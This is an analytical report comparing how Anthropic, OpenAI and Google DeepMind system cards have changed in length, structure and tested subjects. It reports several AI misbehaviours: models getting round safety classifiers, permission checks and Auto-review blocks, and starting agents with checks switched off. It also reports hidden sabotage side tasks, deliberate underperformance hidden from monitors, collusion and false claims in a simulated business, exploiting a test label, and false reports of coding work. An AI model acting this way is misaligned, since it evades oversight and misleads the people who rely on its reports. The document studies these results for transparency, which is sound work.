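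Anthropic and xAI both scored about 80% in the Atlas, but in the Transparency Index Anthropic earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for built-in protections, while xAI earned none in either category. Different indicators therefore can't fully explain why xAI did so much better in the Atlas. A lack of cooperation doesn't explain the gap between the companies in the Index, because neither had submitted a report. Either xAI had nearly caught up by the time of the Atlas, or the Atlas's scoring is too coarse to distinguish the two companies.

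Later evidence suggests that coarse scoring explains xAI's 80% in the Atlas. The language models that label disclosures can give no mark above "detailed", so a developer that explains far more scores no higher. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, whose evidence ran to June 2026, gave Anthropic a C+ for Risk Assessment and xAI a D−. The institute described "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, with no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, and found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Campsie and colleagues described Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. If they are right, xAI got its 80% for much less extensive documentation.

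xAI's F overall exaggerates how badly it did on the subjects that a system card covers. The average includes governance, existential safety and current harms, in each of which it also got an F, and at 0.65 it fell just short of a D−. On Risk Assessment alone xAI came fifth of nine, ahead of four companies that failed. The survey worked against it too, since xAI didn't respond for the first time since the index began. That cost it credit on one indicator and left the reviewers with less evidence for others.

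## How have Anthropic's Claude system cards changed since Claude 3?

Anthropic now publishes longer system cards than its main competitors, but its early documents for Claude were short by comparison. In March 2024, it published a single model card of a little over 40 pages for Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (from smallest to largest). Benchmark scores filled the largest part, and catastrophic risks took up only a few pages. Anthropic reported the results for Claude 3.5, released in June and October 2024, in addenda to the *Claude 3 model card*. The first Claude document titled "system card", for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, was about as long as the Claude 3 card, and the documents grew longer after that.

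| Card | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | A little over 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A little over 40 |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
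| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

The page count for Claude 4 comes from Samadi, and the one for Opus 4.5 comes from Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Counts for 2026 come from three other commentaries: *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), an *Overview* of the Mythos Preview card, and *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a LessWrong review. Counts of the same card can differ by a page or two because Anthropic amends its cards after publication.

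Mythos is a class of model above Opus. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the *Overview* describes its card as the company's first for a model without a general commercial release. Fable, which followed in June, is the same model as Mythos with stricter biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so one card covers both. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards.

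The cards grew more than sevenfold in length in the 27 months between Claude 3 and Fable 5, but the next Fable card was a third shorter. Part of the reduction may be because the Fable 5 card, published in June, had to explain the safeguards Anthropic used when it first offered a model of this class to everyone, whereas the September card covered an update to a three-month-old model. The September card could also refer to a company-wide risk report that Anthropic had published in August, which could account for some of the reduction too.

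### Where the growth came from

The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card gives enough page numbers to work out how Anthropic divided its 212 pages.

| Part of the Fable 5.1 card | Pages | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment | 49 | 23% |
| Dangerous capabilities, including cybersecurity | 45 | 21% |
| Capability benchmarks | 40 | 19% |
| Model welfare | 27 | 13% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 | 8% |
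| Agent safety | 13 | 6% |
| Summary, contents, introduction and appendix | 20 | 9% |

The alignment section alone is longer than the whole Claude 3 model card, which had no section on alignment or model welfare. Anthropic introduced both sections with Claude 4 in May 2025. The Sonnet 4.5 card, published that September, added analyses of the model's internal workings to the alignment assessment. The Claude 4 card left out ordinary benchmarks, but they had returned by November, when the Opus 4.5 card opened with a detailed assessment of the model's capabilities. That card also covered safeguards, honesty, agent safety, alignment, welfare and the tests that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires.

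By the end of 2025, the cards therefore covered all the main subjects of the Fable 5.1 card. They had become more complete up to that point, but their further growth, from about 150 pages to 319, came mostly from saying more about the same subjects, so it is better evidence of greater depth than of greater completeness. Some of the material is lists rather than analysis. The appendix to the Fable 5.1 card has four pages of questions from the welfare interviews and three pages of websites that Anthropic blocked during Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It blocked them because a model with web access might find the answers there, and anyone who wants to repeat the test needs the list.

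Anthropic also reversed the order of the cards' sections. The Opus 4.5 card began with capabilities and ended with the tests for catastrophic risk, and the Opus 4.6 card still had benchmark scores in its second section. In the Fable 5.1 card, the risk tests come straight after the introduction and the benchmarks come last. That card opens with a four-page executive summary that gives the main finding from each part, including unfavourable ones. The Mythos Preview card in April opened with an abstract, but by the end of May Anthropic had switched to an executive summary for Opus 4.8.

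Little of the extra space has gone to training data and process, which the Fable 5.1 card covers in less than a page. The account names broad sources, such as public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models, and explains how Anthropic's web crawler treats sites whose owners don't want them crawled. It doesn't give the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

### The alignment section

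Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5.1 by monitoring use of the model inside the company before release, reviewing records from its training, testing its honesty and examining its internal workings. The alignment section also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

The longest part, at 18 pages, is an automated behavioural audit in which AI models do most of the testing. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, which summarises the cards in plainer language, describes how the company looked for misleading behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of behaviour, such as lying, flattery and claiming to have finished a task that was not done. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. But the reviewing model scores each behaviour even in sessions where that behaviour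 is unlikely to come up, so the scores don't measure how often Claude will lie in ordinary work. Anthropic considers them most useful for comparing its models with each other. In its own audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

Other tests measure whether a model could misbehave without being caught. Anthropic gives the model an assigned job and a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, and has an automated monitor watch for the side task. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded. With the reasoning hidden, Haiku completed the side task undetected 6% of the time on one test, and Opus 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try.

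Anthropic's findings from real use are less dramatic. Its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

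According to the *Overview*, destructive actions fell to 0.8% in Mythos Preview, from 25% two generations earlier, and the model did better than its predecessors on nearly every measure of alignment. Its system card also presented it as the model with the greatest alignment-related risk so far. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

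Anthropic kept extending the section in autumn 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes new tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed seven weeks later. According to Mowshowitz, the card for those two models has a section on whether the model will upload harmful content to public package registries (sites where programmers download shared code) and another on "goal-guarding" (a model's attempts to protect its goals from further training). The Fable 5.1 card has neither heading, and its section on abilities that could help a model evade safeguards has four parts, compared with at least nine in the 5.2 card.

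These additions make a card more likely to include something awkward for its publisher. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 5.5 reports that the model got the best scores yet on the behavioural audit. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared when working as an agent without the usual extra safeguards.

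### The welfare section

Model welfare concerns whether things can go well or badly for an AI system itself. Anthropic's evidence is largely what Claude writes about itself. For the Fable 5.1 card, the company asked Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances in automated interviews. Anthropic also had the model choose between tasks, weigh improvements to its own situation against being helpful, and comment on its constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Separately, the company looked for expressions of distress during training and in use.

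Mythos 5.1's answers about its circumstances were mildly positive and highly consistent across repeated interviews. In use, almost all its negative expressions came from failing at tasks. The most common concern in its answers was whether its reports were valid, since they might be positive only because Anthropic had trained it to answer that way. This is also the main weakness of the method, because training could produce the same positive answer every time, so consistency doesn't show that an answer is accurate.

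Anthropic asked Opus 5 to estimate the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that it answered 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 allowed for the possibility of deserving moral consideration without being conscious. But when Anthropic let the model read material that included the draft system card and extensive internal documents, the estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. Mowshowitz calls this "stacking the deck", though one could argue that a better-informed estimate is a better one. Either way, a figure that depends so heavily on what the model has just read is weak evidence about its moral status.

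The welfare assessment now takes up about an eighth of a card, or more if the interview questions in the appendix are counted, but each new edition may tell readers little that is new. Mowshowitz found few surprises in the assessment for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1's welfare to be broadly similar to that of earlier models. Repeating the same questions still gives the company a baseline, so it could notice if a later model expressed distress far more often.

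### What moved into risk reports

As Anthropic expanded its alignment tests, it moved much of the argument about what the results imply into separate documents. In the Opus 4.5 system card, it committed to producing reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a model will deliberately undermine the people or organisations using it. It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, a few days after that model's system card.

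On the same day, Anthropic corrected the card's description of the commitment, changing "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models" to match its original promise. The correction narrows the described commitment considerably, because a cheap model that exceeds Opus 4.5's capabilities but isn't at the frontier would no longer need a report.

The sabotage report uses the card's findings as evidence in a longer argument. Its first claim is about what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. Its second relies on the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent goals. The third claim, that Opus 4.6 was not able to undermine that assessment, is essential because a model that could hide its goals from the testers might produce the same reassuring results as one with nothing to hide. The system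 card alone contains many of the results but not the full case for trusting them.

A broader Anthropic risk report on Opus 4.6 and other models covers topics that don't fit any single release, such as how a model might sabotage research at other AI developers or distort decisions inside major governments. It also covers a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, and Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for government use. Outsiders would otherwise have little chance to learn how Anthropic assesses these variants, because the system cards mainly describe its more widely sold models.

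By September 2026 the cards depended on these reports. The Fable 5.1 card has about three pages on alignment risk, which mostly update the claims and core argument of the August 2026 Risk Report and link to a redacted copy of it. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The September card repeats the new estimate and the reason for it in two sentences, but readers need the risk report to check the reasoning.

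This resembles how OpenAI's addenda rely on earlier cards, except that a risk report can change a conclusion without a new model release. In the Opus 5 card of July 2026, Anthropic compares that model with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The change came a month later, so anyone who reads only the July card will miss it.

### Tests that Anthropic replaced or left out

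Anthropic has often replaced its benchmarks, which makes progress across the series hard to follow. Mowshowitz quotes November 2025 scores for Opus 4.5 of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line. The Fable 5.1 card's contents list includes SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal but not Verified, and Terminal-Bench is now version 4.0. OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, went from the "Verified" version in the Opus 4.6 card to version 2.0. Comparing a model from 2025 with one from late 2026 therefore requires scores for both on the same version of a benchmark.

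Near-maximum scores on the old versions may explain these replacements, but they can't explain every omission. Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, appeared in the cards for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 but has no heading in the Fable 5.1 card. It measures how much money a model makes, which has no obvious maximum. Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 on the second version, where the previous best was $5,478. It also colluded on prices and made false claims to win, so the test showed behaviour as well as skill. Dropping the test means readers can no longer compare its results from one model to the next.

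Safety tests can reach their limits too. One test in the Fable 5.1 card measures how well a model can run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed to have reached its ceiling. The card includes the result, but readers still don't know whether the model has the ability being tested.

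Tests with human participants take up little space. In the chemical and biological part of the Fable 5.1 card, they fill about two pages, compared with about eleven for automated tests. Two pages can still contain important evidence, and testing people is slow and expensive. In the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Such estimates are cheaper than a human uplift trial, but they depend on how well graders can judge the time needed for work that nobody actually did.

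### Major and minor releases

Anthropic still used an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, but in 2026 it gave even its smaller models full cards. The Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cards use much the same section numbering as the Fable 5.1 card, with alignment in section 6 of the Sonnet card, agent safety in section 5 of the Haiku card, and capabilities in section 8 of both. This makes it easier to compare a small Claude model with a flagship than to compare OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra with the older Terra model it replaced.

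The testing behind a minor card is lighter, particularly for biology. Anthropic ran only automated biological and chemical tests on Haiku 5.5, leaving out those with human experts and participants, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for models that could be of real help to a person with only basic technical training who wanted to produce a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and the rare expertise needed to develop them. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 does not meet CB-2 because Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are more capable and do not meet it.

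Anthropic used similar reasoning elsewhere in 2026. It relied partly on its conclusions about Opus 5.5 to assess Sonnet 5.5. It began its assessment of Sonnet 5 by noting that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and began those of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in much the same way. This method saves work and makes sense when one model is weaker than another in every relevant respect, but a mistake about a flagship can carry over to the smaller models measured against it.

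The comparison needs care. On one part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, the small Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic countered that Haiku 5.5 struggled with using its predictions to design new sequences and with longer, open-ended research. That is a reasonable answer, and readers can weigh it only because Anthropic disclosed the exception. For alignment risk, Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 separately rather than relying on capability alone, noting that a less capable model can still behave in unintended ways.

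Major releases also get more outside scrutiny. The Opus 5.5 card, for instance, includes a summary by the independent evaluator METR (2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The *Transparency Hub* condenses each system card to a few pages, but the selection of results varies. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 features political even-handedness and honesty, the one for Haiku 5.5 features elections and agents, and the one for Opus 5.5 includes conversations about disordered eating. Every summary covers the tests for catastrophic risk. To compare two Claude models on most other subjects, a reader still has to open both cards.

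## How have OpenAI's system cards changed since GPT-4?

OpenAI's system cards started out longer than Anthropic's but have grown less steadily. The GPT-4 card of March 2023 had 60 pages, while Anthropic's card for Claude 3, a year later, had a little over 40. The card for GPT-4o, a model with built-in speech, was roughly half as long as GPT-4's. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 was about as long as GPT-4's, and the full cards of summer 2026 were longer still, with much shorter updates in between. The contents changed more than the length did. The GPT-4 card surveyed risks and illustrated most of them with examples. The recent cards consist mainly of test results, many of which support a judgment about whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

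### The GPT-4 card

Most of the GPT-4 card dealt with twelve risks: false statements, harmful content, unequal treatment of groups, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviour, interactions with other systems, economic impacts, overreliance, and acceleration, the worry that releasing GPT-4 would push rival developers to hurry. OpenAI didn't rank the risks or rate the model on any of them.

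The evidence in the GPT-4 system card came largely from outside experts OpenAI had asked to attack the model. For a typical risk, the card shows a prompt and the replies from an early version of GPT-4 and the released version. Such an example shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. The card gives few numbers, though OpenAI did report that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world in general, and 29 points higher at sticking to a supplied text.

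Expert red teamers can notice dangers that nobody has written a test for, but their work is slow and hard to repeat in the same way on the next model. OpenAI has since automated much of this work. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without any redesign. For Astra, OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for only one portion of such testing, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it searched less.

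Human experts still took part in testing Astra, but some supervised the model instead of devising attacks themselves, as experts had in 2023. In one cybersecurity test, Astra looked for unknown flaws in a widely used browser while OpenAI's specialists supervised it under rules that forbade them to give it any ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI had the model adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

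### From twelve risks to three tracked categories

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, nine months after the GPT-4 card. The framework covered four kinds of severe risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. In the GPT-4o card of August 2024, OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low for the rest. In that December's card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it rated the model Medium for both persuasion and weapons.

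A second version of the framework, published in April 2025, reduced the tracked categories to biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and kept only the levels High and Critical. The card for o3 and o4-mini, published the same month, was the first to use this version, and OpenAI found that neither model reached High in any category. The new version dropped persuasion, the tracked category closest to the GPT-4 card's heading on disinformation, although language models had become better at writing persuasively.

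In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 was High for cybersecurity as well. In September 2026, Astra became the first model at Critical, but only for cybersecurity.

The levels have specific definitions. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI defines High as giving a novice meaningful help to create a known severe threat. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. In cybersecurity, a model meets the Critical threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions:

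- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI now arranges the evidence according to these definitions. Under each biological level, the Astra card lists several tests, most with an "indicative threshold". One test for the High level has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, its estimate of the score that only one expert in five would beat, and Astra scored 55.78%. In the GPT-4 card, a chemist's impression of a few conversations could serve as evidence. A score with a threshold is easier to check than an impression, though OpenAI still has to decide how much weight to give each test.

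The Preparedness Framework can take up much of a system card. In the GPT-5.6 card, the Preparedness section runs from page 32 to at least page 79, about three-fifths of the document. OpenAI gave each of the three tracked categories about eleven pages, including self-improvement, where none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold.

### Which subjects stayed

A comparison of headings shows which subjects OpenAI considered important enough for a section or subsection of their own.

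| Subject | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests or content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological or other weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | No | No | No |
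| Economic impacts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jailbreaks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception of users | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Users under 18 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Obeying restrictions | No | No | No | Yes |

A card can cover a subject without giving it a heading. The Astra card has no privacy section, for example, but OpenAI tested whether the model would leak private data while working as an agent. Nothing similar replaced the section on economic impacts. The headings that disappeared mostly concern effects on society, which are hard to measure by testing a single model before release.

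OpenAI's system cards covered bias for longer than the other topics they dropped. The GPT-5.6 card included one bias test and spent less than a page on it, since the bias and Preparedness sections both begin on page 32. The Astra card, published two months later, had no bias section, and OpenAI didn't explain the omission in the card.

OpenAI has also dropped part of the method it used to estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's rules in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted how many of the new replies broke the rules. OpenAI estimated 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns, for example, and predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. When OpenAI ran the method on GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic, the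 estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

For the Astra card, OpenAI ran this kind of simulation only on its internal coding tasks. Over 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card has no equivalent forecast for ChatGPT. Its tests of harmful requests use deliberately difficult examples, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Readers can therefore learn more from the GPT-5.6 card about how often an ordinary conversation might go wrong.

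### What the new sections test

The tests on obeying restrictions check what Astra does when it meets a barrier. Some involve Auto-review, a second model that checks an agent's riskier commands and can block them. Each of these runs begins just after a block. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In other tests, the barrier was a warning in the work environment, such as an access-denied error. OpenAI found that both models looked for a way round these warnings more often, Sol in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

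A third test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks. Still, these tests address a practical question that barely arose when OpenAI published the GPT-4 card, because few people in 2023 let a model work unattended on their computers.

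To test for deception, OpenAI checks whether a model is honest about obstacles. In one test, the model gets a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final answer doesn't mention that the tool didn't work. In another test, OpenAI looks for false claims about coding work, such as the model saying it checked something when it hadn't. OpenAI reported that Sol failed the first test ten times as often as Astra, and the second four times as often.

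OpenAI added the section on users under 18 in an August 2026 update, which included tests of its teen safety standards for the first time. The tests cover subjects such as eating disorders, dangerous challenges and emotional reliance. On eating disorders, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808, compared with 0.635 for the previous default model in ChatGPT. The Astra card has the same six categories, and OpenAI reported gains over Sol in all of them.

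Health now has one of the more carefully reported tests. HealthBench Professional grades answers to questions from clinicians, and a long answer has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the score. With S for the raw score out of 100 and L for the average length in characters:

adjusted score = S − 1.47 × (L − 2,000) / 500

Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, so the length adjustment lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Models whose answers average less than 2,000 characters gain points. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. GPT-6 Sol's raw score of 59.5 was well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 64.1, but its answers were about half as long, and after the adjustment it leads by 60.8 to 60.5. OpenAI gives both scores and the lengths, so a reader who cares more about completeness than brevity can use the raw scores.

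The largest addition is on monitorability, which is how well people and automated monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour. GPT-5.6's card had about five pages on this within its alignment section, and Astra's has a whole section, which includes some unfavourable results. In one test, OpenAI told models to do badly on an assessment of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if Astra attempted it. This matters because the card's verdicts on whether a model crosses a threshold depend on the model having tried its best in the tests. However, Astra underperformed because OpenAI instructed it to, so the result is evidence that it can hide deliberate errors but not that it tends to.

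### Full cards and updates

Free Systems lists nine OpenAI cards from April 2025 to September 2026, or roughly one every two months. OpenAI actually published more often than that, because the list leaves out some documents. It released a preview card for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the full card on 9 July, an update on 6 August and the Astra card on 3 September. It added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and another on its "dots" agents a week later. Some versions still get little coverage. For instance, the GPT-5.4 card covers the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro.

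OpenAI reruns a fairly standard set of tests in the updates and saves most of the slower or newer work for full cards. The Sol and Luna appendix uses the same headings as the main Astra card, so the difference is easy to see. The table counts each of OpenAI's own named tests once, however many categories or versions it has, and leaves out tests by other organisations.

| Area | Full Astra card | Appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
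|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests, users under 18, agents and images | 6 | 5 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 4 | 4 |
| Health and false statements | 3 | 3 |
| Alignment | 10 | 7 |
| Monitorability | 8 | 4 |
| Biology and chemistry | 10 | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 5 |
| AI self-improvement | 5 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 58 | 40 |

The appendix has more than two-thirds as many tests as the main card, which is a lot for an update. It keeps nearly all the tests of ordinary use but omits tests that need more work or matter most for a very capable model, such as the expert-supervised hacking and the tests of deliberate underperformance. It also has no results from outside testers, which the main card includes. OpenAI skipped the tests for the Critical biology level on Luna, reasoning that Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Anthropic made much the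 same argument for its small Haiku model.

OpenAI cut more from the system card for the August update to GPT-5.6. The card has no sections on alignment or bias. Self-improvement went from about eleven pages to less than one, biology from about eleven to seven, and cybersecurity from eleven to six. The update released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while the July versions stayed in OpenAI's coding and work products. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way, and the capability tests at the highest.

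An update can still report worse safety results. The July card does not cover the August version of Sol, which scored 0.901 in simulated conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant drop from the 0.967 of the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

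The standard set of tests also changes from one document to the next. By September OpenAI had updated five of its alignment tests, and the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review rose from 5% to 7.3% on the new version, though the model was supposedly the same. Results on the broken-search test changed more. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra in the main Astra card, but almost 50 times as often in the dots appendix (77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra).

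OpenAI also drops tests, usually because recent models score near the maximum. For Astra it dropped three cybersecurity tests and two older prompt-injection tests, one of which it had used in the August update four weeks earlier. It also retired two biology tests for other reasons. One asked the model to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, without revealing that exactly one in each group of five would do so. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". Retiring a test like that is sensible, and OpenAI published the test's final scores. But dropping tests means that few measurements run through the whole series, and hardly any go back to GPT-4.

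### Length and the web hub

The page counts show growth between full cards, with a sharp drop for the update.

| Document | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | At least 79 |
| GPT-5.6 August update | 6 August 2026 | At least 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | At least 71 |

Astra's figure is the page on which its Preparedness section begins, so the full card was much longer. The same section took up at least 48 pages in the GPT-5.6 card. If Astra's section was about as long, its first PDF had almost 120 pages, twice as many as GPT-4's.

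The part of the card before the Preparedness section grew from 31 pages to 70 in two months. Some of that growth came from moving outside tests of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards. In July, OpenAI put these tests in the Preparedness section, where they filled about three pages. The Astra card puts such tests in its sections on alignment and monitorability. Those two sections contain 35 of the main card's 56 figures, so they probably account for most of the growth.

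OpenAI's system cards are still modest by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz, who reviews both companies' cards, called the preview card for GPT-5.6 "a light read" and noted that it lacked much of what Anthropic includes. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, published the same month, is 319 pages long.

OpenAI was using Deployment Safety, its web hub for system cards, by December 2025, when it linked to the GPT-5.2 card there. Each section of a card has its own web address, so a new card can link to the relevant part of an old one. The PDF of the GPT-5.6 card, for example, links to particular tests in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards. OpenAI publishes cards often, and these links let it refer to a method without explaining it again.

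OpenAI can also extend a card on the hub, as it did by adding appendices to the Astra card. It first published that card with 22 tables and 56 figures. The appendix on Sol and Luna added 14 tables and 29 figures, and the one on dots added 14 figures. By the end of the month, the card had 36 tables and 99 figures.

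## What does Google DeepMind publish about Gemini, and in which documents?

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, covered the first two generations in long technical reports. In 2025 it switched to short model cards, and it paired the card for Gemini 3 Pro with a separate framework report. In October 2026 it published a safety report on its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, that is well over twice as long as the two Gemini 3 Pro documents combined.

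### From technical reports to short cards

Google described Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 in March 2024 in technical reports written like research papers. Each report had one chapter on safety, but most of the space went to a full account of the model's abilities. Google DeepMind's later card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview links to page 78 of the 1.5 report, so that report is at least 78 pages long.

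The order changed with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. The first document with any safety results was a model card of a few pages, which Google had still not published on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported the delay. A Google spokesperson later told Fortune that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family". One critic quoted in the article worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

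Google had posted a fuller account of Gemini 2.5, a technical report, by July 2025. The report covers four models, from 2.5 Pro down to 2.0 Flash-Lite, and has at least 43 pages. For a few months before it came out, the short card was the main public record of the company's best model. Google reworded that card in May to separate two versions of 2.5 Pro after applying the name "Preview" to the earlier one.

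### What the Gemini 3 Pro card leaves out

Google published two safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has eight pages on the model's design, training data, uses, benchmark scores and everyday safety tests. The last page, on severe risks, contains only a results table and a link to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which includes the same table within 25 pages of explanation.

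| Topic | In the card | Only in the framework report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Answers are accurate and sometimes usable, but not complete or new enough to help much | Results on three outside benchmarks; experts' attempts to extract help in all four fields |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, and none of 13 newer ones | Gemini 2.5's score of 6 out of 12; the number of attempts; two solutions that used shortcuts |
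| Harmful manipulation | No significant gain over earlier models | A study with 610 people; more frequent use of manipulative techniques |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but well below the warning level | Results for each task; time limits; an outside test of research sabotage |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness passed, and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | Signs of deception; the readability of the model's reasoning; transcripts in which it suspects a test |
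| Testing by outsiders | Nothing | Findings in all five areas above |
| Safeguards | A list of methods | Which requests the model should refuse or accept; protection against theft of the model |

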